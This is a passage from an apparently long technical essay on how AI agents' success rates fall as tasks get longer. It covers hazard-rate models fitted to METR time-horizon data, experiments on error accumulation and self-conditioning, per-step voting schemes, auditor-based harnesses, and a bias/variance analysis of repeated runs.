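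Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under a constant hazard, which Ord's curve assumes, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. (Opus 4.6's ratio of 0.10 in Zhao's refit is much further off.) Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

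People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The difference could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

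In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard in response to an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has a second adjustable number, the shape *k*:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*)

The constant *c* sets the timescale. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord. But the estimate of *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6, and it was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout, while *k* hardly changed.

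The hazard plausibly falls as a task goes on, since an agent that misunderstands its instructions will usually go wrong early, and one that has not failed in the first hour has probably understood them. If it does fall, agents would succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter tasks.

### How a mix of easy and hard tasks looks like a falling hazard

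METR's short tasks and long tasks are different tasks, which weakens this inference. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The last column of the following table extrapolates from the average success rate on one-hour tasks to longer tasks, assuming a constant hazard.

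| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant-hazard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 7% |

The agent fails almost all of the long hard tasks, so its successes at eight hours are nearly all on easy ones, where the hazard was low from the start. This makes the hazard seem to fall steeply during a task if one looks only at the averages. Demographers have long known this effect from death rates in mixed populations, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025.

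In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Zhao proved that if METR's curve has a slope β of 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces it exactly, and so do mixtures in which the hazard rises within every task. The shape *k* within a task can be any number from β upwards. For example, a curve with a slope of 0.8 is compatible with a falling hazard (*k* = 0.8), a constant one (*k* = 1) or a rising one (*k* = 2). The same holds for Weibull curves, so Hamilton's estimate of 0.6 shows only that *k* is at least 0.6.

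More data of the same kind would not help, because the mixtures fit the curve exactly. No curve of either type can show that the hazard falls within tasks, but within Zhao's model, a slope above 1 would show that it rises. The slope is above 1 only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratio was almost exactly a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a tenth for Opus 4.6, so neither curve shows whether the hazard rises or falls within tasks.

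### What repeated runs add

Running each task twice shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which the curve does not show. If every task were either always solved or never solved, the chance that both runs succeed would equal the chance that a single run does. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult, it would be the square of that chance. The actual figure lies in between, and it is higher the more the tasks differ.

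In the example above, both runs succeed on 87% of the one-hour easy tasks and 25% of the one-hour hard ones, which averages 56%. A single run on two-hour tasks has the same average success rate, because with a constant hazard two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. Zhao shows that the chance of two successes at length *t* equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. One can therefore measure how much longer tasks have to be before the single-run success rate drops to the two-run rate. A factor of two means the hazard is constant, a smaller factor means it rises within tasks, and a larger one means it falls.

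Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, tasks had to be about 1.45 times as long, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9, which points to a rising hazard. Of the ten models in the newer data with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, nine had intervals entirely below two. Clear evidence of a falling hazard would require an interval entirely above two, and none of the many variations of the analysis produced one. Zhao also cites a study by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

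This evidence for a rising hazard is not strong. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed real people, none of the ten intervals was entirely below two. Runs launched together might also succeed or fail together for technical reasons, which would exaggerate how much the tasks differ. To address this, Zhao compared runs from different batches, but only five of the ten models had enough such runs. Three of those five still showed a rising hazard.

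A larger problem is that METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths. Using such data to study the tenth hour of a ten-hour task requires assuming that the task's first hour is as hard as a separate one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. This could easily be false, since a ten-hour task for a person may involve a huge and confusing codebase from the start. Success would then fall quickly with task length even if the hazard never rose during a run. Zhao proves that such a violation usually can't be detected from final results alone. If success on each task would fall when the task was made longer, some model that satisfies the assumption always produces exactly the same results.

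### The same steps inside a longer task

An evaluator can test the assumption by checking runs partway through. Suppose the short and long versions of a task have identical first 24 steps, and the evaluator records whether each run is still correct after step 24. Any difference between the two versions in the share of correct runs then comes from how the task continues.

Zhao built a task to measure how success changes with task length. The model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies its current value by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. If the starting digit is 3 and the first entries are 2 and 1, the first result is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, attempted 100 problems eight times each at each length.

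In the 24-step version, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got every step right. In the 48-step version, only 573 of 800 (72%) got those same first 24 steps right, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. Accuracy on these steps was lower in the longer version for 65 problems, the same for 18 and higher for 17. In repeats with new problems, the drop ranged from 9.5 to 14 points. Because 24 steps were too easy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Zhao compared its accuracy on the first 48 steps in 48-step and 96-step versions, and found a drop of 31.5 points.

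The longer version has longer lists and also requires more results. To separate these two changes, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results.

| Source of the drop | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Asking for more steps | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| An added sentence limiting the answer to the first results | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
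| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer input accounts for the whole drop, and the effect of asking for more steps is too small to distinguish from chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer input accounts for about half. Some of the rest comes from runs that gave no readable answer, which Zhao counted as failures. With those runs excluded, asking for more steps still lowered accuracy by about eight points. Qwen3-8B's longer lists added just 144 tokens to the prompt, which is very little for a current model. The model also wrote 1.4 times as much when given the longer lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether it had trouble finding the right entry or lost track during a longer chain of thought.

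Qwen3-8B's extra errors in the 48-step version of the task came late in the 24 steps it shared with the shorter version. With the sampling settings its developers recommend, the model was equally accurate in both versions on the first six steps. On steps 19 to 24, among runs that had been correct until then, it made a mistake in 1.8% of runs of the shorter version and 13.4% of runs of the longer one.

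Checkpoints within the 48-step runs also show that the *p*ᵗ formula can be badly wrong. If the second 24 steps had been as reliable as the first 24, at least 51% of these runs should have got all 48 steps right. Zhao's figures for the first experiment imply that no more than 22% did. Comparing the two halves of the same run does not require the prefix assumption, so the hazard rose within at least some of these problems. When Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and posed the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

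These were two fairly small models doing arithmetic without tools, and nobody knows whether the long tasks in METR's suite are also harder from the start. The result still undermines any conclusion about the hazard drawn from METR's data alone, including the rising hazard that Zhao's own reanalysis suggests. Evaluators could resolve the question with little effort by generating tasks with matching openings and recording whether each run is on track at a fixed point. In Zhao's data, this method usually revealed the effect even with 50 problems at one length and 50 different ones at the other.

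### How long a task can an agent do with 99% reliability?

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three curves imply very different task lengths at high reliability. Under a constant hazard, the length completed with probability *s* is the 50% horizon times ln(*s*)/ln(0.5). Under a Weibull curve with shape *k*, it is the 50% horizon times that ratio raised to the power 1/*k*. The table uses a Weibull shape of 0.7 and sets the slope of METR's type of curve so that it matches the Weibull curve at 50% and 80%.

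| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 41 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 11 seconds |

At 99% success, the constant-hazard curve gives a time horizon six times as long as the Weibull curve does. Even the two curves that agree at 50% and 80% differ by a factor of two at 99% and more than three at 99.9%. Ord reports that when the curves are fitted to METR's actual data, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as that of METR's type of curve. Both fit the data about equally well, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

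Measuring a 99% horizon directly is also hard. METR does not report one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a faulty test, even a perfect agent will score only 99%. Given the flat stretch that Fithian found, an agent that falls short of 99% on 20-minute tasks may do no better on three-minute ones, and a smooth curve through that range will be misleading.

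Mixed difficulty also affects the 99% horizon, whichever curve is right. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the agent averages 99% success only at task lengths of about 1.6 minutes. On the easy tasks alone, it reaches 99% at nearly nine minutes, so a user who can recognise easy tasks can safely delegate much longer ones. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which separating the typical task from the average over all tasks changed even the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

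A team that needs 99% reliability would do better to test the agent on the team's own kind of work than to estimate a 99% horizon from a published 50% one, which requires choosing a curve for how success falls with task length. If the agent completes 300 separate, representative tasks of the intended length without a failure, the team can be about 95% confident that the agent's failure rate on such tasks is below 1%.

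## Why steps fail more often in long runs, and how checked short steps help

When Zhao lengthened an arithmetic problem, models made more mistakes on steps they had done reliably in a shorter version. A long run gives an agent more text to search, more of its own mistakes to read, and more chances to reach a step it usually gets wrong. Clearing the history helps with the first two problems, but it may not help with a step the model gets wrong even with a clean start.

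### Failing to reason or failing to follow a plan

Much of this research responds to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple by Shojaee and colleagues. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made longer without becoming more complicated. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero as more were added. Shojaee and colleagues interpret such failures as a sign that the models only appear to reason.

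A small, constant error rate per move can produce a collapse like this without any sudden loss of ability. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost never with ten.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models failed at execution (carrying out the steps), not at planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order). They argue that the models must have known the plan because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) cite two further findings in *LEAD* that fit this view. Apple's researchers found that writing the solution strategy into the prompt hardly helped, and a reply by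 Opus and Lawsen reported that the same models could write a program that produces the whole solution.

The line between the two kinds of failure is not sharp. Pushkin and Abbé gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy for two puzzles. Its errors on the Tower of Hanoi were mostly wrong moves, while its errors on the other puzzle mostly came from writing down the resulting board incorrectly after choosing the right move. Choosing the wrong move could be called a failure to reason if applying a rule to a position counts as reasoning. But both kinds of error occurred with the plan supplied, so a better plan would not have prevented them.

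### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which a model can fail only at execution, because it is given the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word as its plan, looks up the word's number and adds it to a running total.

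They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models lasted considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

Later turns were also less accurate than early ones. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn only on whether the model correctly updated its own previous total. If the total should be 40 but the model has written 43, and the next number is 5, then 48 counts as correct. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong, so the score would have stayed level if step accuracy had been constant.

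### How earlier mistakes lead to new ones

The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

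Larger models handled long runs better, and three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But even these three became less accurate as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because language models are trained to predict the likely continuation of a text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is more likely.

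The histories full of planted errors were artificial, since few real runs contain so many. The researchers also tried keeping only the most recent turns, with the model's natural errors left in, and the models lasted longer. Deleting old turns removes old errors but also shortens the history, so either change could explain the gain. Deleting them is safe in this task only because the model needs just the latest total, but the agent fixing the web shop's delivery dates may need to know what it tried an hour ago.

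In models trained to reason, reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for correct results instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the software drops the chains of thought from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. An ordinary model's accuracy still fell when it was prompted for a chain of thought. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. The extra text filled the Gemma models' context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new errors while checking.

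If the Qwen3 result holds for other reasoning models, self-conditioning on past answers explains few failures of current agents. But the result only covers mistakes from earlier turns. The software drops nothing within a single long chain of thought, and Zhao found that a Qwen3 reasoning model became less accurate towards the end of one.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one answer while staying at least 80% accurate. DeepSeek-V3 could not do four without a chain of thought, whereas R1, the reasoning model built on it, did over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These counts date from September 2025 and don't show what models of late 2026 can do, but the size of the gap between answering directly and reasoning first is still informative.

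Evidence of self-conditioning in real agents is weaker. The researchers read other people's notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% on online shopping and 48% in a text-based household game looked like self-conditioning. But an agent that keeps repeating a failed action might be imitating its own history, or it might just not have found a better action.

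### Failures in ordinary agent tasks

Agents usually have to make their own plans, which adds other ways to fail. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They either added steps that every solution required or joined several tasks into one. The performance of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet mostly declined gradually at first and then dropped abruptly. The length at which it dropped differed greatly between settings, with the drop coming after very little lengthening in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks.

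A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven categories. About 72% of the failures arose during the work, through bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment or accumulated errors. The rest came from false assumptions, limited memory and what the paper calls catastrophic forgetting. In one example of forgetting, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payment tables. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index on them, although the instruction is still in its context.

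Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. Their main text gives failure shares by setting rather than by task length, so it shows that these failures are common in failed runs but not that their share grows. The failure categories are also unclear. On 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed with each other only moderately (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the language model agreed well with one of them (0.84).

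This result conflicts less with Sinha and colleagues' findings than it seems to. This study's "planning error" includes taking a wrong action despite having a suitable plan, which Sinha and colleagues would call an execution error. The test setups also differ. Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan and found that execution still failed, while this study kept planning in the task and found that it often failed too.

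### One step per call, with a vote on each

If a long history makes steps less reliable, an engineer can start each step in a new context that contains only what the model needs for that step. Because each step is short, it is practical to ask the model several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

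Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software made several calls with the same information and counted identical answers as votes. It accepted an answer only when it led every other answer by *k* votes, then passed the new position to the next step.

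The effect of *k* is easiest to work out if there is only one wrong answer that competes with the right one. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, and the second contains *k* more wrong votes than right ones. The first is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely, which gives the probability that the vote picks the right answer:

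*P*(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The chance of completing the whole task is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table below shows the result for a million steps with a step accuracy of 99%.

| Required lead (*k*) | Average votes per step | Wrong decisions | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0% |
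| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead, *k*, by one vote makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed, and uses a third more compute. Each extra vote in the lead makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so a task 100 times as long needs a lead of only five for about the same success rate. Less accurate models need much larger leads. For 99% success over a million steps, a model with 90% step accuracy needs a lead of nine, and one with 60% needs a lead of 46 and about 230 votes per step.

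Meyerson and colleagues estimated the step accuracy of several models on a sample of moves, then chose the commercial model with the lowest expected total cost. This was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors but would have cost more overall. With a lead of three, GPT-4.1-mini completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The software also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and prompted the model again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. On such a simple step, a long answer usually meant that the model had become confused. In one example, it misread the position and then kept repeating the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Discarding these answers is sensible even if length causes none of the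 errors, because a new attempt will probably avoid the confusion.

### Steps that the model keeps getting wrong

The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. If a model gets a particular step wrong 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen. With a required lead of four votes, the right answer would win only 16% of the time, and with a lead of ten, less than 2%. One such step in the million-step task would reduce the overall success rate from 99% to 16%.

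The Tower of Hanoi has few such steps, but Meyerson and colleagues found signs of shared errors. Across all moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers removed some of the shared errors, but one move still needed 18 votes before the right answer was far enough ahead.

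Pushkin and Abbé found a puzzle on which the method fails. In Checkers Jumping, a row of *n* red pieces and a row of *n* blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The models got most moves right almost every time, but a few wrong more than half the time. With one move per call and a lead of three, o4-mini solved few of the puzzles with more than 11 pieces per side. The cause was a few hard steps rather than the number of steps, since the puzzle with 12 pieces per side takes only 168 moves, far fewer than a million.

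The hard steps involved copying long rows of identical letters. The model would leave out one red piece or add an extra blue one, and the next call would start from that impossible board. Because each call received only the current board, no later call could detect the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this a no-recovery bottleneck. It arose partly because the test did not allow tools. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that giving each piece its own number might prevent many of these errors, and a few lines of code would certainly do so.

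A remedy called LEAD makes the model look further ahead when it seems unsure. The software collects several votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. The software rejects any attempt that contradicts the moves already made and counts the rest as votes on the current move until one answer leads by three votes. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces per side in 76% of runs.

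Varying the starting point made the biggest difference. In one version of the puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when a call started at that move, but every time when the call started two or three moves earlier. When all the extended attempts started at the current position, o4-mini's success rate on the 13-piece puzzle fell to zero. The hard moves also differed between models, so votes from several models might be more independent than repeated votes from one.

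LEAD used about seven million tokens per solution on that puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting and under half a million for a single answer per move. Unanimous votes don't prove that a step is correct, but LEAD looks ahead only when votes disagree, so it misses errors that every vote shares. With 17 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 agreed on the same wrong move so often, even across 17 votes, that the researchers had to raise the number of votes to 70.

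Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly, perhaps for a related reason. At every turn of the running total, they sampled enough direct answers from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to match the token count of one chain of thought, and took the most common answer. A larger model and the same model with a chain of thought both did better. The votes all followed the same growing history, including its mistakes, while Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a clean position. A shared history would push the votes towards the same mistakes, though neither study tested this explanation.

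Voting also works only when software can compare the answers. That is easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where two correct moves are identical, but harder for the web shop's date bug, where two correct fixes may not share any lines. A developer could ask another model to judge whether two fixes are equivalent, but this adds a new source of errors. Where a reliable test exists, running it on each fix is better than counting votes, because the test can pass a correct fix even if only one attempt in five produces it.

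### How small should the steps be?

The formula of Meyerson and colleagues favours small steps, but not necessarily the smallest. If one call covers *m* moves, a vote is useful only if the model gets nearly all of them right, so the cost grows with 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), where *p* is the accuracy per move. For 99% step accuracy and about 99% success over a million moves, ten moves per call cost only about 9% more than one. A hundred moves per call cost twice as much as one, and a thousand cost about 17,000 times as much. This calculation understates the cost of large batches because it assumes that accuracy stays the same over longer stretches. It also understates the cost of single steps because it ignores the cost of resending the instructions with every call.

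In both puzzles, researchers supplied the strategy and the division into moves. Most tasks don't come already divided. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with a system in which GPT-4.1-mini also generates ways to split a task, which are then chosen by vote. The system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached about 95% accuracy on six-digit pairs. Multiplication is an easy case because there is an agreed way to break it up.

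Splitting a task badly can do harm, because a milestone helps only if the agent can stop there. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that must reach a total of 100 by adding random amounts. One version adds between 6 and 14 at a time. If its instructions divide the task into 20 stages of 5, with an allowed error of 2, it overshoots most of the stages. The same agent can hit larger targets by combining several additions.

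They also tested a real agent on 32 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of software and system-administration problems. One model wrote a plan with between one and ten steps, and a second model used the plan to attempt the task. The success rate was highest with six steps. This is weak evidence for six, because the agent attempted each task only once with each plan, and a difference of three tasks changes the rate by nine percentage points. The agent also received the entire plan in one prompt and worked in one continuous run. The experiment therefore tests how detailed instructions should be, but doesn't show whether six steps would also be best if each step were a separate call followed by a check.

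In one of these tasks, the agent succeeded when the plan covered only the first three steps: read the inputs, work out which sizes are feasible, and choose shared shapes. With the full ten-step plan, it kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished. This is a single case, but it fits a plausible approach in which a person plans the first steps and the agent works out the rest. A person writing a plan in advance knows how to begin but can only guess what the agent will discover, so the later steps are more likely to be wrong.

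### Checking progress against the environment

An agent can work in stretches of many actions, with a check after each stretch, as a middle course between single moves and one unbroken run. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task and chooses the next subtask, but has no access to the computer. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. An auditor, which may look at files and screens but not change them, then checks what the executor did. The manager marks something as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it, and the software discards the executor's history before the next round.

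This removes mistakes and dead ends from view while keeping the facts that later steps need. In one task, an ordinary agent found that a dialog box in a network analysis program did not respond, but kept trying it for more than 400 steps. In the new system, the manager recorded the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later executors collected most of that evidence in other ways.

An auditor that inspects the files has an advantage over an agent that only rereads its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside evidence. An executor might report that it has formatted every heading in a document because the page looks right. In one test task, the auditor opened the underlying file and confirmed that all 15 headings had the required style.

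Ma and colleagues compared their system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the same Qwen 3.7-Plus model in both. On 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line, their system completed 80.7% and Claude Code completed 51.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the figures were 77.2% and 69.7%. On a test of desktop tasks, their system scored 8.3% and the baseline scored 2.8%, but this comparison is less fair because their system could also use the command line, while the baseline worked through the screen, one action at a time.

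Some of these gains might come from more computation. The new system used 2.3 times as many tokens on the 114 mixed tasks, and the auditor accounted for about a fifth of the system's tokens. On Terminal-Bench, however, the system used 24% fewer tokens than Claude Code alone and still completed more tasks. On 17 game-related tasks, it tripled the token use of Qwen 3.7-Plus but reduced that of Claude Opus 4.7 by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer repeated attempts.

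The main experiments introduced the written record, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so they don't show how much the auditor contributed. In most of them, the same model also filled all three roles. The auditor can catch a careless slip because it looks at the result afresh, but it may share the executor's misunderstanding of the task. If the web shop's owner wants delivery dates in the warehouse's time zone and the model assumes the customer's, the auditor could check every order placed near midnight and still approve the wrong dates.

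## Whether longer runs fail in less predictable ways

Retrying and voting catch slips far better than misunderstandings. An agent that mistypes a file name will probably get it right on the next run, but if it wrongly thinks the shop owner wants delivery dates in the customer's time zone, it will probably think so on every run. The value of retrying and voting on long runs therefore depends on which kind of error becomes more common as runs get longer.

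### Bias and variance across repeated runs

Statisticians divide a predictor's error into bias, the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and variance, the scatter of its predictions around that average. Textbooks usually consider the scatter from retraining the predictor on new data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead keep one trained model fixed and run it many times on the same question.

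To apply this to a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences between its row and the correct one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. The squared bias is the same sum for the average of all the rows. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual rows and that average row. Squared bias and variance add up exactly to the average error, and error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

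error-incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

Suppose two models each get half of their answers right on a test with four options per question. In every run, Model A gets the same half of the questions right and picks the same wrong option on each of the others. Model B answers each question correctly in half of its runs and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options. The table also includes Model C, which is never right and picks evenly among the wrong options.

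| | Average error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 67% |
| Model C | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 33% |

Model C scores only 33% because missing the right answer every time counts as a consistent mistake.

The formula is simpler for a unit test, which code can only pass or fail. If an agent's code passes with probability *p*, the average error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is therefore *p*, so it is higher on tests the agent passes more often.

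### Longer runs, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), questions about AI safety, and fixing bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with unit tests. The researchers collected at least 30 runs per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they did three runs with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the examples. They also asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, so that uncertainty could appear in the probabilities instead of as random choices between options.

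The researchers then sorted the questions by average reasoning length, or by number of actions for the coding tasks, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions, across all models and tasks.

Longer reasoning also went with harder questions, but a higher error rate alone doesn't explain the trend. If a set of unit tests were equally hard, making them all harder would lower *p* and with it the error-incoherence. The measure rises only if the errors become more evenly spread over runs.

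To hold difficulty fixed, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at their median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, meaning that the longer runs were less consistent in where they failed.

### Is length the cause?

The median split rules out difficulty as an explanation, but other explanations remain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may support only one or two of a question's options, while a long argument can support more of them. If so, longer reasoning would lead to more varied answers from any model because of how the questions are built.

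Confusion could also make runs both longer and more scattered, if confused runs go wrong in different ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In the coding experiment, some of the scatter may also come from the 250-message limit, since a run that reached it counted as fixing nothing.

The strongest evidence against length as the cause comes from the same study. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy increased and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra tokens alone made errors more incoherent, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more room to backtrack and correct itself. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" relative to the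 length of their reasoning. They found no clear relation between this frequency and error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent "Waits" went with more error-incoherence, so the mechanism is still unknown.

If a run takes far more steps than usual for its task, the operator has reason to expect that any failure will be an unusual one, but choosing a higher effort setting is not a reason to expect this.

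Averaging over several runs reduces error-incoherence much more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For Model B above, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 2/3 to 1/6 and error-incoherence from 67% to 33%, but Model A would gain nothing. Averaging requires each run to start from the same position, which is impossible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a database.

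On MMLU questions that needed little reasoning, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the questions with the longest reasoning, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

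In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that repeatedly takes a small step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The paper also cites a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, AI models and organisations to be less coherent. Only 11 people did the ranking, and their impressions are weak evidence about the errors of language models.

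### From scattered errors to future misalignment

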